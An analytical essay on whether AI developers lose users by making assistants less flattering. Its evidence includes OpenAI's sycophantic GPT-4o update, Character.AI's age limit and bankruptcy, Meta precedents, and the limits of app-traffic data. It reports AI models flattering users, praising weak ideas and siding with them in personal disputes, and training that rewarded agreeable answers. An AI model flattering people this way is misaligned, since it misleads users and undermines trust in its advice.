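Some people would expect a less flattering assistant to lose no users or usage in the long run, because people return to what is useful. On this view, flattery is like a misleading headline, which attracts clicks but makes readers less likely to trust the site later. OpenAI comes close to this view when it treats return visits as evidence that ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to". After withdrawing the flattering GPT-4o update, it also said it would change how it used feedback to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction.

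Other products provide reasonable evidence for this. Reducing flattery is more like reducing clickbait or tabloid videos than cutting advertisements or notifications, since people often choose to click on such material, whereas advertisements and notifications interrupt them. Participants in the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues describe generally believed that many kinds of quality measure significantly increase long-term retention. Changes to content quality are also one of the few areas where Sigerson and colleagues' participants thought reversals were more common.

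But users can only reward honesty if they find out that flattery has served them badly. Someone whose assistant praises broken code will find out when the program fails, but someone whose assistant takes their side in a quarrel with a friend may never find out. Live Science's *AI for breakup texts?* describes an experiment in which more than 2,400 people talked to flattering and non-flattering chatbots. Participants rated the two as equally objective, and the flattering answers made them more likely to want to use that chatbot again for relationship advice. The experiment didn't measure what they would do after a year, but it gives some reason to doubt that users would eventually notice the difference.

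The view that honesty causes no lasting loss of users or usage is therefore more plausible for coding than for personal advice, and a developer would need long-run data on both to settle it. If the view is right, making the assistant less flattering helps both users and the business, so the developer deserves credit for good judgement but hasn't made a sacrifice.

### Forced costs and savings

A developer may lose users by changing its assistant when a court, a regulator or public anger left it little choice. The loss is real, but it is weaker evidence of the developer's motives. The net financial loss also depends on how much refusing to make the change would probably have cost.

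Suppose a less flattering Parley would earn $5 million less over a year. If keeping the old manner carried a 20% chance of a $30 million court judgment, the expected cost would be $6 million, so a firm interested only in money would make the change and expect to be $1 million better off. If the chance were only 5%, the expected cost would be $1.5 million, and the firm could expect the change to leave it $3.5 million worse off.

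Few real cases are purely voluntary or purely forced. Digital Trends, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that people had filed at least 13 lawsuits against OpenAI over alleged harm from GPT-4o, which the company has since retired. The October 2026 update came about two weeks after Arizona's attorney general sued OpenAI. According to Tom's Guide, she accused the company of hiding features that made ChatGPT extraordinarily flattering in order to keep people using it. The lawsuit may have hastened the update but can't fully explain it, because OpenAI had been working to reduce flattery since spring 2025. Character.AI's age limit also followed lawsuits.

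Public complaint can also push a developer towards a more flattering assistant, as it did when OpenAI removed GPT-4o. There is better evidence that a developer acted by choice if it kept its assistant less flattering despite such complaints than if it was responding to critics of flattery. In each case, it helps to know when the developer decided and what it had already planned. If the law required part of a change, only what the developer did beyond that requirement can count as voluntary.

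Lost usage may also save money, because each answer takes computing power and shorter answers generally need less. Suppose Parley's less flattering version loses 20,000 users and $300,000 in monthly subscriptions, but its shorter answers save $200,000 in computing. The firm has still lost 20,000 users, but its net loss is only $100,000. If most of the people who leave are on a free plan, the firm could make more money than before. OpenAI's October update was meant to make answers more concise as well as less flattering, and it mostly affected people outside the Plus and Pro plans. It may therefore have saved on computing even if it lost users.

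Meta (2022) describes a similar case at Instagram, where a model chose notifications by how much they would change what people did instead of by how likely people were to click on them. Instagram sent substantially fewer notifications and used fewer resources, and engagement did not decline. If Meta had publicised only the notifications it chose not to send, the change might have looked like a sacrifice.

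### A template

A developer could use the wording below, replacing Parley's details with its own.

> On 1 March we released a less flattering version of Parley to all users. We would otherwise have released candidate A, which had the same abilities and had passed our launch review. We assigned 10,000 users at random to each version and kept them there for six months. We chose our measures and the length of the test beforehand. After six months, 55% of the people assigned to the released version were still using it, compared with 57% for candidate A, a loss of 2 percentage points with a margin of error of 1.4 points. We estimate that the choice cost us $1.8 million in subscriptions across all users over those six months and saved $1.2 million in computing. No law, regulator or court required the change, and we decided on it before we faced any lawsuit or public complaint about flattery.

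## What leaks and court records have revealed

No AI developer is known to have published a statement as specific as Parley's. Most of what outsiders know about the private figures comes from court records and from employees who talked to reporters. This evidence makes it likely that an assistant's manner affects how much people use it, but it does not show how large any AI developer's loss was. The two social-media cases at the end do include figures, and they show that even published figures can be hard to interpret.

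### The ChatGPT update that won its test

In its spring 2025 account, OpenAI said that trial users had liked the flattering GPT-4o update, but it left out the results. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) gave a fuller account that November in the New York Times article *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Some spoke with the company's approval, and others stayed anonymous because they feared losing their jobs.

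OpenAI's engineers made many versions of the update, each with a slightly different training recipe. They kept the handful that scored best for intelligence and safety and tried these on some users in A/B tests. Four employees said that users preferred the answers from one version, known inside the company as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

The second half of that sentence matters more because it is about retention. In its post on the episode, OpenAI said only that the people who tried the model seemed to like it. The employees' account is the closest thing on record to a comparison of retention between a more flattering ChatGPT and a less flattering one.

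The two accounts also differ on how much warning the company had. The Model Behavior team, which looks after ChatGPT's tone, thought that HH did too much to prolong conversations and gave too much praise. According to three employees, the team set up a channel on Slack, the workplace messaging service, to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI wrote in its post that its hands-on testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some were more worried about tone and style. Both accounts could be true if the Slack discussion was left out of the formal test results, but anyone who read only the post would underestimate how much warning the company had.

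OpenAI finished releasing HH on Friday 25 April. The most vocal users hated it immediately, and by Sunday the company had decided to drop it. That night it changed ChatGPT's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began returning everyone to GG, a version from late March.

GG was also one of "the last couple of" updates that Altman said had made ChatGPT too sycophantic. OpenAI kept it because going back any further would have lost gains in maths, science and coding. The move from HH to GG therefore removed only some of the flattery, and even a perfect measurement of its effect on usage would not show how much usage OpenAI would lose by removing the rest.

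We don't have that measurement either. Suppose 200 million people a day would use ChatGPT with GG. ChatGPT would have lost 200,000 daily users by dropping HH if HH had raised that number by 0.1%, or 6 million if HH had raised it by 3%. Users would be "more likely to come back" with HH in both cases, so we can't estimate the loss from that phrase.

Flattery may not fully explain HH's result either. The update also changed how ChatGPT used memory and gave it more recent data. HH was the best of several candidates, so part of its lead may have been luck. The trial took place before people began mocking HH for responses such as telling one person that a "soggy cereal cafe" had potential. A few more weeks of such responses could have driven users away, but HH was not available long enough to tell.

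Other evidence about GPT-4o also makes a real trade-off likely. The Wall Street Journal reported in late 2025 that ChatGPT showed people pairs of answers millions of times a day, and that OpenAI trained GPT-4o on their choices. People involved in the training said the company called this LUPO, for "local user preference optimization". Early versions trained heavily this way did not improve much on internal tests of science and reasoning, but the finished model was very popular with users. If a model becomes more popular without becoming much more capable, its manner is probably part of the reason.

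OpenAI's diagnosis of HH fits this. The company had added a training signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it concluded that such ratings can favour agreeable answers. Whether users like an answer and whether they return the next day are different measures, but HH apparently did well on both.

When OpenAI was free to choose between its testers' doubts and its users' approval, it went with the users. It withdrew HH after a weekend of public ridicule, when keeping it would also have hurt the company. The withdrawal therefore doesn't count as a sacrifice when judging OpenAI's motives.

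### Code Orange, and the last users of GPT-4o

In October 2025, two months after GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as the default, ChatGPT head Nick Turley declared a "Code Orange" in a message to all employees. Hill and Valentino-DeVries learned of it from four people with access to OpenAI's Slack. Turley wrote that the company was facing "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the new, safer version of the chatbot wasn't connecting with users. He linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

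I would not expect a product chief to tell his whole company that the safer model was failing with users unless he believed it.

That makes the message the best public evidence that a less flattering ChatGPT lost some usage. But the 5% is a target, which OpenAI could have set to recover lost users, take some from Google, or simply keep growing. Turley also blamed competition, and a better rival would have drawn people away regardless of GPT-5's personality.

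OpenAI could separate these causes because it had tested GPT-5 against GPT-4o on live traffic before the launch, but nobody has leaked the comparison. It also had good usage data. Turley told the reporters that in early 2023 the company hired an audience measurement firm, which it later bought, to track how often people used ChatGPT each hour, day, week and month.

The same month, Altman said that OpenAI had mitigated the serious mental health problems and that ChatGPT could be more of a friend again. Customers could soon choose a "friendly" personality, among others. Within about ten weeks of GPT-5's release, OpenAI was trying to win back whatever it had lost because of the model's cooler manner.

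OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers after the complaints in August, then removed it from ChatGPT for good in February 2026. When it announced the removal, the company said that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

The 0.1% figure is low partly because most users were on the free plan and didn't have the option. If 5% of users pay, then 0.1% of all users is 2% of those who could choose. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users in autumn 2025, and 0.1% of that is 800,000 people, although OpenAI may have been counting from its smaller daily total.

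The figure suggests that the retirement can't have driven away a large share of ChatGPT's users. It doesn't measure how many people left in August, when the default changed, which is probably the more important question. Anyone who had already left was no longer there to choose GPT-4o. Some of those who stayed had also got used to its successor, as one would expect after six months whether or not the switch had been painful.

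### Character.AI before and after its age limit

Karandeep Anand, Character.AI's former chief executive, said more about lost users than OpenAI has. He told TechCrunch, in an interview that BusinessGhana republished, that the company had lost much of its under-18 user base because of earlier protections for teenagers, such as filtered characters, limits on romantic conversations, a tool for parents and notices about time spent. He expected "some churn to happen further" once the company ended open-ended chat for minors in November 2025, but did not know how many teenagers would leave and how many would move to its videos and interactive stories.

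The head of a start-up would usually be reluctant to admit this, since investors don't like to hear that users are leaving. But Anand's company was also facing lawsuits over harm to teenagers, and a regulator would have been reassured to hear that fewer teenagers were using the platform. He gave no figures, so "much of" the base could mean a third or three quarters.

Fortune (2025) reported that the company first capped minors' chats at two hours a day and lowered the cap over the following weeks, so some teenagers may have left before the final date. The company cited regulators' inquiries among its reasons, which makes any resulting loss only partly voluntary.

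On 12 October 2026, Character Technologies, the company that runs the platform, filed for bankruptcy in Delaware. Bankruptcy requires a company to open its books to a court, and usage figures soon appeared in the press. Mint reported roughly 12 million active users. Finance.ua's *Перший гучний крах ШІ-стартапу. Чому Character. ai продають*, drawing on 404 Media's reading of the court papers, gave the same number as a monthly count and said that these users spent an average of two hours a day with the chatbots.

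A year earlier, Anand had given a figure of about 20 million. The difference of about 8 million users may not be due to Character.AI's age limit.

In legal complaints against Character.AI, the Kentucky Attorney General (2026) and the Commonwealth of Pennsylvania both said it had over 20 million users. The Los Angeles Times' *Disney strikes $20-million deal for Character.ai’s assets* repeated that figure when reporting on the company's bankruptcy. Infobae's *Character.AI será vendida en una subasta por quiebra* (2026) describes a separate count of accounts, which a group of US states took from court documents when they objected to the company's sale.

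| Date | Count | Who gave it |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | About 20 million monthly users, less than 10% of them declaring an age under 18 | Anand |
| January 2026 | Over 20 million monthly users | Kentucky Attorney General |
| May 2026 | Over 20 million monthly users | Commonwealth of Pennsylvania |
| October 2026 | Over 20 million monthly users | Los Angeles Times |
| October 2026 | About 12 million monthly users | Court papers, via Finance.ua |
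| November 2026 | Over 21 million US accounts, over 2.1 million of them with a stated age under 18 | Objecting states, via Infobae |

The later figures of 20 million are more likely to be repeats of an old figure than new counts. If every row were a new count, Character.AI would have kept all its users for ten months after the age limit and then lost 8 million in the week it went bankrupt. Kentucky also says in its complaint that over 180 million people visit the website each month, which is nine times the complaint's own figure for active users and is probably a count of visits rather than people.

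If the fall from 20 million to 12 million users was real, self-declared minors could account for at most a quarter of it, because there were fewer than 2 million of them among the original users. The age limit could explain the rest only if about 6 million of the other users who left were minors who had given a false age or adults who left because of the age checks. There must have been some of both, but 6 million is a lot to attribute to these two groups.

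Adults had plenty of other reasons to leave. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) relays 404 Media's account of a declaration to the court by Colin Adams, who succeeded Anand as chief executive. He wrote that the company had introduced advertising in mid-2025 and in-app purchases in early 2026. To save money, it had also moved to cheaper computing and begun adapting openly available models instead of developing its own. Disney had demanded the removal of its characters, and Character.AI said it had complied. Any of these changes might have driven users away, and the published totals don't separate their effects. Outside traffic data can't separate them either, because the tracking firm Similarweb doesn't count under-18s separately, as Sherwood News noted.

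The count of accounts does separate minors, but it doesn't show whether they kept using the service. Minors held about 10% of US accounts in November 2026, close to the share of monthly users that Anand had given a year before. People who stop using a service often leave their accounts open, and Character.AI had ended minors' chats without closing their accounts, so the share could have stayed at 10% even if every teenager had stopped using the service.

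The average of two hours a day also can't show whether usage held up, because it leaves out everyone who quit. It is unclear whether it covers every day or only the days on which someone opens the app. If it covers every day, 12 million users would spend a total of 24 million hours a day. If it covers only the days of use, and a typical user opens the app on ten days in 30, the total would be 8 million hours a day.

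### What the bankruptcy papers suggest about the money

The revenue figures are more informative. Business Today's *Character.AI bankruptcy explained*, citing Reuters, reports that monthly revenue peaked at $5.3 million in August 2026, nine months after Character.AI stopped minors from chatting. Subscriptions brought in $2.8 million of that, according to Finance.ua, and Bot Mutiny reports that they never brought in more in a month.

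This is decent evidence against a large and lasting loss of subscription revenue. It can't rule out a smaller one, since subscriptions might have grown more without the limit. The other $2.5 million came from advertising, a new business whose growth could easily have hidden a loss of teenage viewers.

The limit may have saved the company money. Finance.ua cites estimates that the company earned about 44 cents per active user in August and spent 58 cents per user on computing. If the minors who left were average in both respects, each departure saved the company a net 14 cents a month, or $280,000 a month for 2 million people. Teenagers probably weren't average, and if they chatted longer and paid less than adults, the company would have saved more.

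In his bankruptcy declaration, as Bot Mutiny relays it, Adams wrote that the company had "at all times" struggled with profitability. It had spent $13.8 million a month on computing in 2024, more than twice the most it ever earned in a month. Koebler (2026), in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, reports that the company partly blamed its legal costs but said that the business was unsustainable even without them. Adams's public statement, quoted in CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*, blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", which a reader could take to mean that lawsuits and child-safety rules had bankrupted a healthy business.

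The sale may make the effect of the limit harder to establish. On 2 December 2026 the company named a newly formed firm, Smirks and Pangs, as the winning bidder for the platform. CNA's *Character.ai to sell app and ongoing business for $24.7 million cash* reports that other considerations brought the bid to $32 million, and that Disney would pay a further $20 million for a technology licence. Both sales still needed a judge's approval, and a hearing was set for 7 and 8 December. According to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the buyer will not receive minors' accounts or the associated data. That is good for the teenagers' privacy, but the new owner may be unable to work out how the limit changed their use. Others may be unable to do so either, unless someone preserves suitable aggregate figures.

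### Facebook's 50 million hours

On 31 January 2018, Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told investors that recent changes, including showing fewer viral videos, had reduced time spent on Facebook by roughly 50 million hours a day. He presented this as a loss the company had accepted to make people's time on the site better spent.

The 50 million hours come to only about two minutes for each of Facebook's 1.4 billion daily users. Revenue that quarter was 47% higher than a year before, so the lost time had done no obvious damage to the business. Facebook did not publish the experiment behind the estimate, and outsiders couldn't tell how that reduction compared with the time people would otherwise have spent.

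The company's daily users in the United States and Canada had also just fallen for the first time, by about a million. When usage is falling anyway, a chief executive has an obvious reason to describe some of the decline as a choice. Zuckerberg's estimate could still have been accurate, and a false statement to investors would have carried legal risks that a remark in an interview does not.

In September 2021 the Wall Street Journal began publishing articles based on internal documents copied by Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager. Some of the documents concerned a change to Facebook's feed, announced in January 2018, that favoured posts likely to prompt what the company called meaningful social interactions. Facebook had publicly said that the change was for users' well-being and that it expected them to spend less time on the site. The documents showed that staff had also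 been worried about a decline in comments, likes and reshares during 2017, and hoped the change would reverse it.

The documents weaken the case for calling the whole effort a sacrifice, though they do not refute the loss of 50 million hours, which came mostly from earlier changes to video. Facebook seems to have been willing to lose minutes of passive viewing partly because it wanted more of another kind of engagement, which it feared was declining. An AI developer could similarly shorten its assistant's answers while encouraging people to come back more often, then truthfully report the lost minutes without mentioning the extra visits.

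### Meta's forecast for teenagers

The most specific estimate of an engagement loss to emerge from a court case concerns Instagram, which is owned by Meta, Facebook's parent company. School districts, families and states have sued Meta and other social media companies in a federal court in California over harm to young people. In a brief made public in November 2025, the plaintiffs say that Meta's researchers recommended in 2019 making teenagers' accounts private by default, so that strangers could not easily contact them. According to the brief, the company asked its growth team how this would affect usage, and the team answered in 2020 that Instagram would lose 1.5 million monthly active teenagers a year.

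Unlike Altman's remark about growth, this forecast specifies a metric, a group of users and a change. It also predates the lawsuit, so nobody wrote it to influence the court.

The size of the expected loss is still hard to judge. For a service with 50 million teenage users, 1.5 million would be 3%, and for one with 15 million it would be 10%. "A year" is also ambiguous. The team may have meant that the losses would accumulate, reaching 4.5 million after three years, or that the total would settle 1.5 million lower. The forecast also came from people whose job was growth, and they may have been too pessimistic about anything that hindered it.

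Meta's spokesman replied that the plaintiffs had relied on "cherry-picked quotes and misinformed opinions", and pointed to the protections the company had since introduced. His reply was mainly an objection to how the plaintiffs selected their evidence, not a denial that the growth team made the estimate.

Meta eventually changed the default. Instagram began making new accounts private for under-16s in July 2021 and extended private accounts to teenagers generally from 2024. The company should be able to compare the growth team's forecast with the actual loss. If the loss was close to the forecast 1.5 million, internal forecasts might be a reasonable substitute for experiments that a company never ran. If it was far smaller, readers should be wary when an AI developer bases its estimate of a large loss on a forecast alone.

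The plaintiffs cite the forecast to argue that Meta put growth ahead of safety. If Meta had made the change in 2020, the same document would have been strong evidence that it put safety first. A developer that accepts a loss of users or usage therefore has good reason to keep its earlier forecast of that loss.

### Judging evidence that someone chose to reveal

People who leak documents or file lawsuits pick material that suits their purpose. Suppose Parley's makers ran 12 tests of more flattering versions, and flattery raised retention in four, lowered it in four and made no difference in the rest. A worried employee could leak the four tests where retention rose, and a loyal executive could cite the four where it fell. Both would be reporting real results, but a reader who saw only one set would be badly misled about how flattery affected retention.

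The cases that become public can be unrepresentative even if nobody intends it. The public knows about HH because OpenAI released it, and OpenAI released it because it did well in its A/B test. If other flattering candidates did badly, OpenAI would have dropped them quietly, and reporters would have had no reason to ask about them. HH is therefore good evidence that a flattering model can make users more likely to return each day, but not that flattery usually has this effect.

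The four employees who described HH's result may all have looked at the same chart. Their agreement makes it more likely that the chart existed, but it doesn't make the test behind it any larger or longer. Similarly, much of the coverage of Character.AI's finances traces back to 404 Media's reading of one declaration. Bot Mutiny says it could not retrieve the declaration itself.

A better test is whether the evidence hurts the person supplying it. Turley had nothing to gain from telling his own staff that a safer model was failing with users, whereas an executive who tells the public the same thing may want credit. Plaintiffs suing over harm to children want a company's forecast losses to look large, because that suggests a motive for delay. A company claiming to have made a sacrifice also wants them to look large, so a low estimate from either side would deserve more trust than a high one.

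Readers should try to work out what share of the affected people each number represents. OpenAI's 0.1% looks different as a share of paying users, and Facebook's 50 million hours look different as two minutes per user. When this is impossible, as with Meta's 1.5 million teenagers, the number can show little more than that the company expected a loss. Comparing totals from different dates, such as Character.AI's 20 million and 12 million, requires even more care because they may not measure the same thing.

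Statements under oath generally deserve more weight than statements to the press, since a lie can lead to prosecution. Adams's declaration is therefore a better guide to why Character.AI failed than his press statement. But the oath covers only what the witness asserts, and the reported parts of his declaration don't give a figure for the age limit's effect. A legal complaint is weaker than sworn testimony because it sets out what one side hopes to prove. It can also repeat an outdated number from a website, as the complaints against Character.AI probably did. An unsworn internal document from before the dispute can be better evidence than either, because its author was trying to inform colleagues, not a court.

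*Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) gives the number of Character.AI's bankruptcy case, 26-11603, and the website where the company's claims agent, Stretto, keeps the filings. Someone who wants to know how many users Character.AI lost because of its age limit could check the filings for monthly user counts by age from before and after November 2025, and for the definition of an active user behind the figure of 12 million.

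## What app rankings and traffic estimates can show

Leaks and court records are rare, so outsiders mostly have to rely on app-store rankings and on estimates of app and web use from firms such as Similarweb. These sources can reveal a large change in how many people use an assistant, but they would probably miss a loss of 1% or 2%, and they rarely show what caused a fall.

### Store rankings

Apple and Google publish charts of the most popular free apps, but Apple keeps its formula secret. *A Tale of Two Countries* (2021) lists the known influences as downloads, star ratings, the number of ratings and how quickly an app is growing. None of these measures whether people who already have an app still use it. If 20,000 long-standing users stopped using Parley and the usual number of new users installed it, Parley could keep its place in the chart. It could also drop four places without losing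 any users, because four other apps were downloaded more than usual that week.

Researchers have tried to work out downloads from rank. The usual assumption, which *Sales from Rank* sets out, is that downloads fall away from the top of the chart along a curve:

d = b × r^(−a)

Here d is the number of downloads at rank r, b depends on the size of the market, and a sets how steep the curve is. One method uses two charts of paid apps, one ordered by downloads and the other by earnings. An app's earnings are its price times its downloads, so its price and its two ranks give the shape of the curve. If a is 0.95, the top app gets about 150 times as many downloads as the 200th.

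The method assumes that apps earn money only from their purchase price, and its data come from April and May 2011. ChatGPT and Claude are free to download and sell subscriptions, so the curve may fit them badly. Claude's rise to first place in Apple's US chart on 28 February 2026 gives a rough test. It had climbed more than 20 places in six days, according to *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026), an analysis for the data firm Sensor Tower. On a curve with *a* = 0.95, a climb from 21st to first would mean 18 times as many downloads. But Similarweb estimated that Claude's daily downloads only doubled that week, according to CNN's *Anthropic’s Claude is suddenly the most popular iPhone app following Pentagon feud* (Gold, 2026).

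An app's downloads can also change a lot while it stays at number one. *The Dynamics of Book Sales* reports that sales at number one on book charts typically vary by a few hundred per cent, compared with about 30% at number ten. If app charts are similar, an app could lose half its new downloads and keep first place. A high rank also attracts downloads, since many people look for new apps in the charts.

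### How firms estimate use

A panel estimate starts with a sample of devices. Suppose a firm tracks app use on 100,000 American phones, and 6,000 of them open Parley on a Tuesday. If the country has 250 million such phones, the firm estimates that Parley has 15 million daily users. If the panel has too many students, the firm can give each one less weight. But it can't correct for differences it doesn't know about, if people who join panels confide more in chatbots, for example.

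Apptopia, which sells app data to investors, has a panel of more than 15 million users, so chance alone should barely affect its national averages. Those averages could still be wrong if the panel differs from the public or if its membership changes from month to month.

Different firms' figures don't combine well either. Gold cites Similarweb's estimates that in early 2026 more than 20 million people a day usually used ChatGPT's app and fewer than 2 million used Claude's. Lee put ChatGPT's mobile audience at 60 times Claude's. Both could be right, since the two firms may have covered different countries, but someone who compared an earlier figure from one firm with a later figure from the other could wrongly conclude that usage had risen or fallen hugely.

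Similarweb estimates website traffic by combining a panel with traffic data from internet providers and figures that some site owners share. *Measuring user interactions with websites* (Jansen, Jung and Salminen, 2022) compared Similarweb's monthly figures for 86 sites, averaged over a year, with those from Google Analytics, which counts visits through code on the site itself.

| Measure | Google Analytics | Similarweb | Correlation between the two |
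|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly visits, all sites | 1,704 million | 1,060 million | 0.95 |
| Monthly unique visitors, all sites | 835 million | 439 million | 0.97 |
| Average length of a session | 203 seconds | 464 seconds | 0.54 |

Jansen and colleagues report that Similarweb's figures were lower than Google Analytics' by 19.4% for visits and 38.7% for visitors. The gaps calculated from their totals are larger, at 38% and 47%. But Google Analytics can count one person with two devices twice, so Similarweb may be closer to the true number of visitors.

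The high correlations for visits and visitors are weaker evidence of accuracy than they seem, because the sites ranged from about 2,000 visits a month to 292 million, and even rough estimates can rank sites that different in size. The researchers also excluded five other sites because the two services' figures for them differed by orders of magnitude. All the sites had given Similarweb access to their Google Analytics accounts, so its estimates for them may have been better than usual. Jansen and colleagues also describe a Czech comparison by Prantl and Prantl, in which Similarweb's estimates were within 30% of another service's traffic figures for only 49% of 487 sites.

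A steady error in traffic estimates matters little when judging whether engagement fell. If Similarweb always misses 20% of Parley's visits, a fall from 100 million to 98 million will appear as a fall from 80 million to 78.4 million, which is still 2%. But if the share it misses rises from 20% to 22% over the same period, the fall will appear to be 4.4%. A comparison of yearly averages can't show how often this happens. The figures for session length need the most caution, because Similarweb's sessions were more than twice as long as the other service's, and the two often disagreed about which sites had the longest sessions.

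### ChatGPT's shorter sessions in 2025

Apptopia's figures for autumn 2025 show a decline in ChatGPT use that could at first seem to be the result of GPT-5. Grant's *ChatGPT slowdown; maybe they should have deployed a Vibe Nano Banana?* reported that Americans' time in the ChatGPT app peaked at 28 minutes a day on 30 July and had fallen to 20.5 by late October (down 27%). Among Gen Z, it fell from 31 minutes to 18 (down 42%). Grant's *ChatGPT hits a soft patch* added that people were opening the app less often each day. The number of daily users worldwide had also fallen slightly since 10 September, after two years of strong growth.

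OpenAI released GPT-5, which had a less flattering manner, on 7 August. The timing of the slowdown only loosely fits a reaction to that change. Grant dates the slowdown to mid-September, but users complained within days of the release, so a strong reaction should have shown up in August. Users may have drifted away more slowly, but OpenAI had already withdrawn its most flattering version of GPT-4o in April, and time in the app still peaked three months later.

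GPT-5's faster answers may also have cut the time people needed to spend in the app, and no outside data series can separate that from the effect of less praise.

Competition fits the dates better than the personality change does. Google's image tool Nano Banana drew many people to the Gemini app in late August and September. Meta then added Vibes, an AI video feature, to its own app. The share of ChatGPT users who also used Perplexity, an AI search app, doubled between July and October, though it remained small. Gemini had been growing all year, and its share of visits to AI websites rose from 8.7% in June to 13.3% in October, according to Similarweb data in PPC Land (2026). However, people who disliked GPT-5 may have been more willing to try Gemini. If so, the personality change caused part of Gemini's growth.

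If homework is a large part of ChatGPT's use, the return to school should have pushed use up in September. Similarweb's *Character AI Turns Chatbot Web Users Into App Users* notes that ChatGPT's web visits fell by almost 10% in both June and July 2023. School holidays are one possible reason. But the start of term can still lower the average time per user. Suppose 60% of a day's users spend 40 minutes in the app and the rest spend 10, which gives an average of 28. If students with quick questions replace some of the heavy summer users, so that only 35% of users spend 40 minutes, the average falls to 20.5 even though each group spends as long in the app as before. School doesn't easily explain why use also fell sharply among people over 45 from 25 September. Data from the same weeks of 2024 would be a good check, but Grant doesn't give any.

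People may also have moved from their phones to their computers. *ChatGPT's market share is slipping as Google and rivals close the gap* (Nolan, 2026) reports Similarweb data showing that ChatGPT's web traffic peaked in October 2025, the same month Apptopia found time in the app far below its July level. The web figure measures visits rather than minutes and isn't limited to the United States, so it can't show that people switched from the app to the website. But it does mean that inferring from the app alone that people were using ChatGPT less is risky.

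Churn, the share of users who quit, would help explain a drop in time spent in the app. If churn also fell, users were probably staying but using the app less on their phones. If churn rose, dissatisfaction or competition would be a more likely cause. Grant's two articles give no churn figure.

The series supports only the claim that Americans who opened the app in late October spent about a quarter less time in it than at its midsummer peak. Even that comparison is a little unfair, because measuring from a peak makes any decline look larger. Turley's message to OpenAI's staff that October, about a safer chatbot that wasn't connecting with users, is better evidence that GPT-5's manner reduced usage. Apptopia's figures are consistent with his message, but they could easily have looked the same if GPT-5's manner had made no difference.

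Any loss could also have been larger than 27%, because OpenAI may have added features that kept people in the app longer and hid part of it.

### Two misleading falls

ChatGPT's traffic fell much faster that winter. Its average daily web visits dropped from about 203 million in early December to 158 million in early January, a 22% decline, according to Tech Newsday's *ChatGPT traffic falls as Google’s Gemini gains ground, data shows* (2026). If OpenAI had released a less warm model in mid-December, both critics and admirers could have cited the loss of 45 million daily visits as evidence that the new personality drove users away.

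Most of the fall was probably seasonal. ChatGPT's share of AI traffic went from about 68% to 64.5%, a relative drop of only 5%. If those shares and the visit counts cover the same dates, total visits to AI sites fell by about 18%. PPC Land reports a smaller holiday decline of 10% for general AI sites, followed by a higher peak than in any month since August. Nolan reports that ChatGPT's traffic also recovered in January, though not to its October level. Grant had noticed a similar pause a year earlier, when ChatGPT's daily users stopped growing from mid-December until mid-January.

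Character.AI's website lost 32.4% of its visits in June 2023. The company told Similarweb that many of its users had moved to the iPhone and Android apps it had launched in late May. Similarweb found good support for this. Visits from phone browsers fell from nearly 80% of the site's traffic in May to 68% in July, as one would expect if phone users were switching to the apps. In the United States, the site had about 141,000 fewer monthly visitors in July than in May, but the apps already had 4.2 million monthly users.

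The same check gave a different result for ChatGPT, which was also losing web traffic and had just launched an iPhone app. The share of its visits that came from phone browsers rose slightly, from 28.5% to 30%, so a move to the app was a less convincing explanation. This kind of check is needed before a fall in traffic can be used as evidence of lost engagement.

Similarly, an assistant's market share can fall without its usage falling. Similarweb's *AI Search Stats 2026* (2026) puts ChatGPT's share of visits to AI sites at about 76% in June 2025 and 53% in May 2026, but its number of visits stayed roughly flat because the market grew. If ChatGPT had kept its June 2025 share, it would have had about 43% more visits in May 2026. Rivals' new models, Google's control of Android and OpenAI's own choices could all have contributed to this missed growth.

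### How small a loss can each side detect?

Suppose 40% of an assistant's new users come back after a month, and its developer wants to know whether less flattery would lower that by half a percentage point. A standard rule gives the number of users it needs in each group of an A/B test:

n = 16 × p × (1 − p) / d²

Here p is the return rate and d is the difference to detect. The rule gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size, and a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no difference. With p at 0.40 and d at 0.005,

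n = 16 × 0.40 × 0.60 / 0.000025 ≈ 154,000

A developer with hundreds of millions of users can find 308,000 people for a test without much trouble.

An outsider has only a weekly estimate of total use. Suppose this estimate typically strays by 5% from its trend, because of holidays, news and changes in the panel, and the outsider compares the eight weeks before a personality change with the eight weeks after. By the same standards, the minimum detectable effect, the smallest true change that the data would reliably reveal, is

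2.8 × 5% × √(1/8 + 1/8) = 7%

A drop in the return rate from 40% to 39.5% is a relative loss of 1.25%. If total use fell by the same proportion, the outsider could not reliably detect it. The smallest loss they could reliably detect is 7%, more than five times as large. For a product with 900 million weekly users, that is 63 million people.

This calculation makes detection look easier for an outsider than it is, because it assumes that each week's error is independent of the last. A holiday or a news story often affects several weeks in a row. If the correlation between one week's error and the next is 0.5, eight weeks provide only about as much information as three independent ones, and the minimum detectable effect rises to 11%. Adding more weeks lowers it only slowly. Even with independent errors, detecting a 1.25% loss would take about 250 weeks on each side of the change, or nearly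 five years, during which the developer would have replaced the model many times.

An outsider who finds no drop therefore can't conclude that the personality change caused no loss of users or usage. But if a developer claims to have lost a fifth of its users within two months, a good series of outside data would probably show the loss, unless the developer gained as many new users for other reasons.

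### Comparing an assistant with its rivals

One way to reduce the noise is to subtract the change in use of similar products. Suppose Parley's use falls by 9% after its makers cut the flattery, and a rival app's use falls by 6% in the same weeks because of the holidays. The comparison suggests that cutting the flattery accounts for about 3 percentage points of Parley's fall.

Subtracting a rival app's change from the assistant's works well only if the two apps usually rise and fall together. If both have 5% weekly noise and the correlation between them is 0.8, the minimum detectable effect falls from 7% to about 4.4%. If the correlation is only 0.3, it rises to about 8.3%, because the subtraction adds more noise than it removes.

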